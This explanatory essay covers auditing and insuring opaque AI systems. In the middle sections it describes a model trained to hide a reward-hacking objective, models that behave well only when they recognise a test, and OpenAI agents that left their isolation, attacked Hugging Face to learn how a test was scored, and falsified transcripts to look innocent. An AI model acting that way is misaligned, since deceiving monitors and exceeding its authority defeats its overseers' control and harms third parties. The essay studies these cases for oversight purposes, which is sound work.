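### Security and secrecy

Developers object that wider access could leak the weights or their trade secrets, and that a stolen model could be misused. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can do most white-box tests without taking a copy of the model. A developer can run the auditors' analyses on its own servers and return only the results, let them practise on a mock model before submitting the finished analysis for the real one, or have them work in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person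 with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, and financial auditors have long worked under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

These replies largely answer the objection about trade secrets. They answer the objection about theft of the weights less well, because Casper and colleagues concede that some innocent-looking results might be enough to reconstruct part of the network, and that nobody has yet designed a remote system that is comprehensive, flexible and secure. A room on the company's premises seems the safer choice for the most capable models. Companies also have reason to refuse access because an auditor may find something embarrassing or something that a claimant could use in court, and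 no security measure removes that risk. Casper and colleagues therefore expect developers to keep access narrow unless the law requires more, and they warn that a superficial audit can be worse than none if it leads regulators to relax.

### A model trained to hide its objective

Nobody can tell how good an audit is from its report alone, since a careful search and a careless one can both find nothing. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditors by planting a fault in a language model for them to find. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues first trained the language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited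 flaws that were described in the documents but not included in this later training, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective rather than just a set of specific behaviors.

Four teams who did not know the model's objective had up to three days to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective.

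The result supports Casper and colleagues, but only four teams took part, and the experiment cannot show whether the successful teams benefited more from access to the weights or to the training data. The data included documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. A real model with a bad objective may have acquired it without such explicit documents, in which case searching the data would be much less likely to help. Planting faults is still a valuable method. A regulator licensing auditors could give each applicant twenty models, ten with a planted fault, and count how many faults they found and how many they reported that did not exist.

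### When a model recognises the test

An audit of outputs assumes that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. A model that can distinguish the two might behave well only when it detects a test. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training rewards good behaviour in situations set up by the developer, and the model may learn to behave well mainly in situations that look set up.

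The effect on the statistics is easy to work out. A run of n independent tests without a failure normally puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the tests and never fails in those. Only the remaining n(1 − r) tests provide evidence about unsupervised behaviour, so the bound becomes

3 / (n · (1 − r))

If the model recognises none of the 3,000 clean tests (r = 0), the bound is 0.1%. If it recognises 90% of them, the bound is 1%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, however many tests the auditor adds. She doesn't know r, so she can't tell which of these cases applies.

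In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues tested how well models can tell evaluations from real use by showing them 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both and asking which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models tested, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. AUC here is the chance of rating a random evaluation sample as more likely to be an evaluation than a random sample from real use. More capable models have come out since and may well do better. But a model that can recognize an evaluation when asked may not do so spontaneously, or may not act on it.

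Auditors can look for signs that a model is treating a test as a test. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had another AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the review exposed many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Both precautions depend on the company sharing the reasoning and answering honestly. They also depend on signs of test recognition appearing in the model's written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues found such signs among a model's unspoken concepts, which an auditor who reads only the reasoning could miss.

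### How banks check their models

Banks have relied on models for decades and have developed a routine for questioning them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the standard American guidance, SR 11-7 of 2011, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other bank regulators, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the earlier guidance. The central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

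A bank that validates a model under the guidance assesses whether its design is sound, compares its outputs with what actually happened, and keeps monitoring it. The comparison works even for an opaque network. Suppose a network predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, which is 200 people, and 320 do. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 28, so something is wrong. The bank still has to find out whether the network is at fault or the economy has worsened, since a recession makes many people default together. The bank may also have to wait two years for the defaults to appear, and by then it has made the loans.

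Assessing a model's design could catch a mistake sooner, but a neural network usually has no underlying theory to assess. SR 26-2 accepts that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or to compare the model with others. A bank could, for example, run a readable model on the same applicants and have an experienced lender study the cases where the two models' results differ. This identifies decisions to check but does not explain the network. *Managing explanations* (2025), by Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, similarly suggested that supervisors could accept a less explainable model that performs better, provided the bank manages the extra risk.

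Under SR 26-2, American supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, including chatbots, and AI agents, on the ground that they are new and changing fast. The most developed routine for checking models therefore does not formally apply to the models that people understand least, and each bank decides how to control them.

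### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each "large frontier developer" must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.

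The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the signed act, gives more detail. Its audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit, but the fee must not depend on the result. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking, much as Casper and colleagues suggested. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

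This is an audit of process. The law requires a developer to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the auditor examines whether the developer complied. Suppose the framework promises to ask each new model 50 questions about biological weapons and to add safeguards if it gets more than 30 right. The auditor can check whether the company asked the questions and added any required safeguards. The company may still have complied even if the questions are too easy to reveal anything or the model recognises them as a test. In a bank, effective challenge would include criticism of the questions. An auditor in Illinois can recommend better procedures for complying with the law, but it is doubtful whether she can fail a company for choosing a weak test.

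It is also unclear how much of the network the auditor may examine. She is entitled to what she reasonably needs to audit compliance, and a company could argue that she needs only its test records, not the weights. The law still improves on voluntary arrangements, because the company cannot decline the audit and a false statement about its safety measures is riskier when someone with access to its files will read it.

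### Reconstructing what OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR called on AI companies later that month to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate why the agents acted as they did in the most serious ones. OpenAI then invited METR to investigate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

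They worked from records rather than trying to read the network itself. The records were mainly more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including their chains of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

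The records had problems that accident investigators seldom face. Some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. The ones METR noticed were all small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The copies made mistakes, some of which the investigators took a while to catch, and one summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the copies had lied.

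METR is fairly sure that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It is less sure why. The attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's earlier account, as The Decoder summarised it, was that the agents wanted to steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention, because guarding the answers better would stop theft but would do little about agents that have an impossible task and are looking for a way to fool the grader. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the way the instructions required.

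The evidence for METR's version is better than the reasons people give for their choices after the fact. The agents wrote their reasoning at the time, and often admitted in it that the attack was outside their task. Their reasoning also fits what they did. Many were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so stolen solutions would have been of little use to them. They believed that a program would read their transcripts to check how they had succeeded, and they worked hard to make the transcripts look innocent, although OpenAI was running no such check. They seem to have had no interest in disguising their reasoning. Still, a chain of thought can leave out what influenced an answer, and the agents' accounts are not independent evidence, because hundreds of agents repeated the same reason to one another.

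Rerunning the same agents after telling them that nobody would look at their transcripts would have tested their motive directly. If far fewer had joined the attack, METR's explanation would be much stronger. But METR could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. One researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined in. METR could not follow this up either, because OpenAI had agreed to only seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training. METR's explanation of the motive therefore remained uncertain partly because the network is opaque and partly because METR did not have permission to look further.

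OpenAI also set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove non-public information from the report. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes this. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. Much in the report is embarrassing to OpenAI, so a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong went too far in concluding that nobody could call it independent "in any sense". But the reader is right that METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and proposed that the law compel companies to admit investigators once an incident is serious enough.

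The engrossed Illinois bill gives no outsider a right to investigate. It requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, with a short description of what happened. The July attack might not have counted as such an incident. Nobody was hurt, so the most likely ground for reporting it would be that a model used deception against its own developer to get around its controls. Under the bill, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

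## Insuring harm caused by opaque systems

Like an auditor, an insurer examines a company before anything has gone wrong, but it also promises to pay if something does. Over the past year, many American insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from the policies they sell to businesses, and some people in the industry attribute this to the systems' opacity.

### What makes a risk insurable

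Insurers often judge a new kind of risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurance company Swiss Re, published in 1982. Some of them concern prices, law and public policy. The rest come down to five conditions:

1. Losses are accidental.
2. The insurer can estimate how often they happen and what they cost.
3. They are largely independent of one another, so they don't all arrive at once.
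4. The insurer could pay the largest possible loss.
5. The insurer can observe how its customers behave.

None of these conditions requires the insurer to know how the insured thing works. A motor insurer can't explain why one driver brakes later than another, but it knows each driver's age and record, and it has claims data from millions of others. Drug companies can buy liability cover for medicines whose mechanism is uncertain. Opacity therefore makes a network uninsurable only if it undermines one of these conditions.

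Opacity hardly affects whether losses are accidental, since a hospital doesn't want wrong outputs whatever causes them. It also doesn't stop an insurer from capping what it will pay on each policy. Insurers do have trouble observing their customers, but mostly for reasons other than opacity. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank, a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market found that insurers collect little data on how customers use AI. Suppose half of an insurer's customers test their networks carefully and have a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss, while the rest have a 3% chance. Fair yearly premiums would be $1,000 and $3,000. Even if every network were perfectly readable, an insurer that couldn't tell the two groups apart and charged everyone $2,000 could lose the careful customers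 and be left with those who cost it an average of $3,000 each.

Opacity makes it especially hard to estimate how often losses will happen. An insurer can count a network's errors without explaining them, but the count helps predict next year's errors only if the network's weights and the cases it handles stay much the same. A developer may replace a model every few months, whereas human drivers change slowly.

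In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied Berliner's criteria for insurability to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). It found that the worst problems were the size of the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss, and how little insurers know about their customers. It mentioned uncertainty about the processes underlying generative AI mainly as a reason for insurers to charge higher premiums, which small firms might struggle to afford. It called its ratings subjective.

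### A thousand customers and one model

Independence is the condition that opacity damages most. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss, so the insurer expects ten claims, or $1 million. The variance of the number of claims, which measures how widely it varies around ten, is

np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)

An insurer has n customers, each with a chance p of a loss, and the losses of any two customers have correlation r. Each customer adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of losses, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds r·p(1 − p).

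If the losses are independent, r is 0 and the variance is 9.9. The standard deviation is then about 3.1 claims, or $0.31 million, so a modest reserve will cover most bad years. If r is 0.1, the variance is about 999 and the standard deviation is about 32 claims, or $3.2 million. The expected claims are still $1 million, so an insurer that looked only at the average would charge the same premium in both cases.

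Finding more customers won't solve this. If customers' claims are independent, growing to 100,000 customers cuts the standard deviation from 31% of expected claims to 3%, but if the claims have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about 315%.

A very rare shared failure is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose all the customers use one model, and a hidden flaw has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a loss to every customer at once. If the rest of each customer's 1% chance of a loss comes from separate mishaps, the correlation is about 0.1. The insurer pays around nine claims in nearly every year, but 1,000 claims, or $100 million, in a year when the flaw causes losses.

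Customers who share a model can fail together because they run the same weights. An attack that works on one company's chatbot may work on the others, and a faulty update can reach them all on the same day. The insurer can't learn the risk from its claims records. If a flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, there is still a 99% chance of ten years without one. By the rule of 3/n, the insurer would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below one in 1,000. With an opaque model the insurer has to guess how correlated its customers' failures are, but an engineer who understood the model might be able to tell without waiting. She could say the correlation was close to zero if the flaw needed an odd combination of facts in one customer's files, or high if it depended on the date.

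*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) rated losses from AI diagnosis as independent. That is reasonable for errors that depend on the individual patient, but not for a fault in software that many hospitals use. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and judged dependence on a few large models to be the clearest new problem for insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could bear a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

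An insurer can reduce the danger by spreading its customers over several models. If the 1,000 customers were divided equally among twenty models that failed independently, the standard deviation would be about $0.76 million, compared with about $1.6 million for four models. But only a few companies make the leading models, and a customer may not know which model its software supplier uses.

CSIS contrasts this with cyber insurance, where a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. This overstates the difference because, as CSIS notes, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at many businesses at once in 2024. Insurers still sell cyber cover despite the risk of such simultaneous losses.

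### Exclusions written, approved and used

An exclusion affects a customer only once an insurer has put it into her policy, and a state regulator must approve it first where the law requires that. Verisk, which supplies American insurers with standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance in January 2026.

| Form | What it excludes if the harm arises from generative AI |
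|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, gives Verisk's definition of generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose clearly meets this definition. It is less clear whether a network that labels X-rays does, because an insurer could argue that a label is a response.

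The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. It removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. CSIS objects that a claimant could strip a defendant of its cover merely by mentioning AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, written by a law firm for policyholders, answers such fears by saying that courts traditionally read exclusions narrowly. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes other exclusions. One, from Hamilton Select, is for professional liability policies and applies when the policyholder used generative AI. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

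The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for exclusions, most using Verisk's forms.

An insurer that gets approval for an exclusion might never apply it. AIG said in November 2025 that it had no plans to apply the exclusions it had filed. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A co-founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells cover to fill the gap. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for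 AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading and that most businesses had not checked their policies, but gave no figure for the spread. CSIS says that no institution has mapped the gaps in coverage nationally.

In a CSIS table of 14 AI risks and eight types of business policy, about 80% of the combinations count as excluded. This figure is easy to misread because many of the exclusions have little to do with AI. For instance, a company normally needs a specialist policy for patent infringement, whether or not AI was involved.

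A policy that neither mentions AI nor excludes it may still pay for harm that AI causes, which insurers call silent cover. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed they already had cover for generative AI. National Law Review describes a hypothetical case in which an AI note-taker invents a critical detail, the doctor misses the error, and the patient dies of a misdiagnosis. The doctor's professional policy should pay, because this is ordinary malpractice. Payment is less certain if the false note automatically triggers a prescription and no professional has made a mistake.

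### How much the black box explains

The best-known statement that insurers are avoiding AI because of its opacity comes from Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic, who told the Financial Times in November 2025, "It’s too much of a black box." PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* reports that Mosaic covered some software that included AI but had declined to insure risks from large language models.

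By March 2026 Bertram was Mosaic's head of AI underwriting and was selling cover for AI mistakes. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* describes a policy worth up to €15 million, offered with the reinsurer Munich Re, that pays when a model misses an agreed accuracy target. Mosaic prices it by comparing the model's past predictions with what happened. According to Bertram, nobody has to explain the predictions. His two positions are consistent if he lacked an agreed measure of error and a long enough record for language models. A general chatbot usually has neither, unlike a fraud detector, which has both.

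Berkley's exclusion also suggests that opacity isn't the main worry. Its definition of AI, which Jones Day reproduces, includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would probably cover Rudin's readable loan model as well as the black-box models it competed with. An insurer worried mainly about opacity could have excluded only models that nobody can explain.

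Insurers have other good reasons for caution. The Actuary Magazine's *Insights* notes that historical data on generative AI losses is scarce. In October 2026, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The law is also unsettled. Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, told the Financial Times that nobody knows who is liable when things go wrong.

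CSIS adds that losses vary too much to average. It lists 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes all four to systems that generate false content, but criminals made the deepfake on purpose, and a copyright claim doesn't depend on the content being false. The list is better evidence that "AI risk" is several different risks, which insurers might do well to price separately.

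A short claims history is a bigger handicap when the insured system is opaque. A new type of boiler has no claims history either, but an engineer can calculate the pressure at which it will burst. Without a comparable calculation for a large network, an insurer has little to rely on except past claims. This should become less of a problem as claims accumulate, at least for separate losses. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and CSIS reports that they observed existing policies already paying some claims. Insurers would learn much less from a few years of small claims about the risk of a failure shared by thousands of customers.

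### The cover on sale

Munich Re has insured the performance of models since 2018. Bertram says a seller might guarantee, for example, that a property valuation will be within 10% of the sale price or that a factory inspection system will find 95% of defects.

Suppose the inspection system will see 1,000 defects in a year, and the policy pays €1 million if it finds fewer than 950. If earlier results show that it finds 96% on average, the chance of falling short is about 5%, so the insurer expects to pay €50,000 and charges more than that. If the factory then changes its lighting and the true rate drops to 94%, the chance of falling short rises to about 90%. The insurer can price the policy without knowing how the network recognises a defect, but it must assume that next year's parts and lighting will resemble last year's.

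This kind of policy reimburses the seller for what the seller owes customers under its guarantee, so an injured person, such as a worker hurt by a part with an undetected crack, would still have to claim from someone else.

Specialist liability policies come closer to covering such harm. Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million for losses such as those caused by an AI system's false statements. AIUC offers up to $50 million. Cowbell has announced a policy for small American businesses that use AI agents, available from January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes the policy as covering agents that exceed their authority and some claims for bodily injury. These descriptions come largely from the companies' own announcements. Leung and colleagues warn that their study of such products measures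 what insurers publicly claim to cover, and that the contracts may cover less.

Sellers of AI insurance disagree about which customers are safer to insure. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS thinks this is because underwriters can more easily check a company's work when the company controls the model. Testudo, by contrast, planned its policy for businesses that use other companies' models and said it would not yet cover developers.

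AIUC also requires customers to be certified against its own standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. AIUC has a reason to make the standard demanding, because it loses money if certified agents do harm. But it would sell few policies if few customers could meet the standard.

### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers can make AI safer without any new law by charging careful companies less or refusing to cover careless ones. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities still adopt the safety codes it drafts. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's website, argues that insurers should require testing, documentation and monitoring from companies that use AI. Its model is cyber insurance, where applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their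 security, and well-protected companies pay less. According to the essay, cyber insurers' demands improved practice across the industry.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied that record in 2025 and found that cyber insurance had largely failed as a regulator. According to CSIS's summary of their work, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of on security, and their requirements were shallow and poorly enforced. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the criminals. This is stronger evidence than the essay's, because Schwarcz and Wolff examined the results, while a questionnaire shows only what insurers asked. The essay's other historical example doesn't help its case either. By its account, insurers guaranteed mortgage investments before 2008 without being able to assess them, which helped spread the financial crisis.

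CSIS accepts the criticism but argues that cyber insurers lacked the means to see inside their customers' systems. It recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems for insurers. The proposal is reasonable, though Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, also sponsored the paper. Verification won't help much if insurers don't insist on it. Testudo advertised that its policy would involve no "invasive, time-consuming audits", the kind of competition that Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

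Low limits also give an insurer less reason to pay for safety. Suppose a fault could do $1 billion of harm, and an inspection costing $200,000 would cut its yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. The inspection would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $25 million would save an average of only $125,000, so it wouldn't pay for the inspection. Compulsory insurance doesn't solve this if the required amount is small. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI models, describes the worse kind of mandate as one that makes many developers and deployers carry modest cover for all sorts of harm.

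Fire insurers also had the advantage of knowing that brick burns less readily than wood. An AI insurer can require a hospital to test its network on every scanner and keep old versions of the weights, since those precautions make sense for any network. But it can't easily tell which changes to the network itself would prevent failures, because nobody knows enough about how the network works. Pooled records of incidents would help insurers find out which precautions are associated with fewer losses. CSIS wants the federal government to set up a database of incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff are sceptical of insurers as regulators, but they want regulators to require the collection of such data.

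### Who pays when the policy does not

An exclusion leaves legal liability unchanged, so the liable company has to pay out of its own money, and some companies have much more than others. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, far less than claimants are seeking from it, but it can raise money from investors. Small companies that use its models usually can't, and OpenAI's standard business terms limit what they can recover from it to what they paid in the previous twelve months, except for claims that the model infringed someone's intellectual property.

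Suppose a clinic pays $24,000 a year for a chatbot under terms like these. The chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and a court orders the clinic to pay the injured patient $2 million. If the clinic's insurance policy excludes generative AI and its assets are worth $500,000, the patient can collect at most $524,000 from the clinic, including the $24,000 it can recover from the developer. The patient never agreed to the contract's limit, so he can also sue the developer, but he would have to prove his case against it.

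A rich company without insurance has a strong reason to prevent accidents because it pays for them in full, but the clinic has less reason because it can't lose more than $500,000, however much harm it does. Exclusions may therefore leave the companies least able to compensate victims with the weakest incentive to prevent accidents.

For failures that hit thousands of companies at once, CSIS proposes an arrangement like the one American law uses for nuclear accidents. Each company would carry its own insurance up to a limit, the industry would jointly pay for losses above that, and the government would pay for the rest. A report by AIUC and others suggests about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second. An official would have to certify that a single AI failure had caused the losses that taxpayers would cover. The source of a nuclear accident is obvious, but if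 thousands of companies reported losses in the same month, engineers might be unable to trace them all to one fault in one model.
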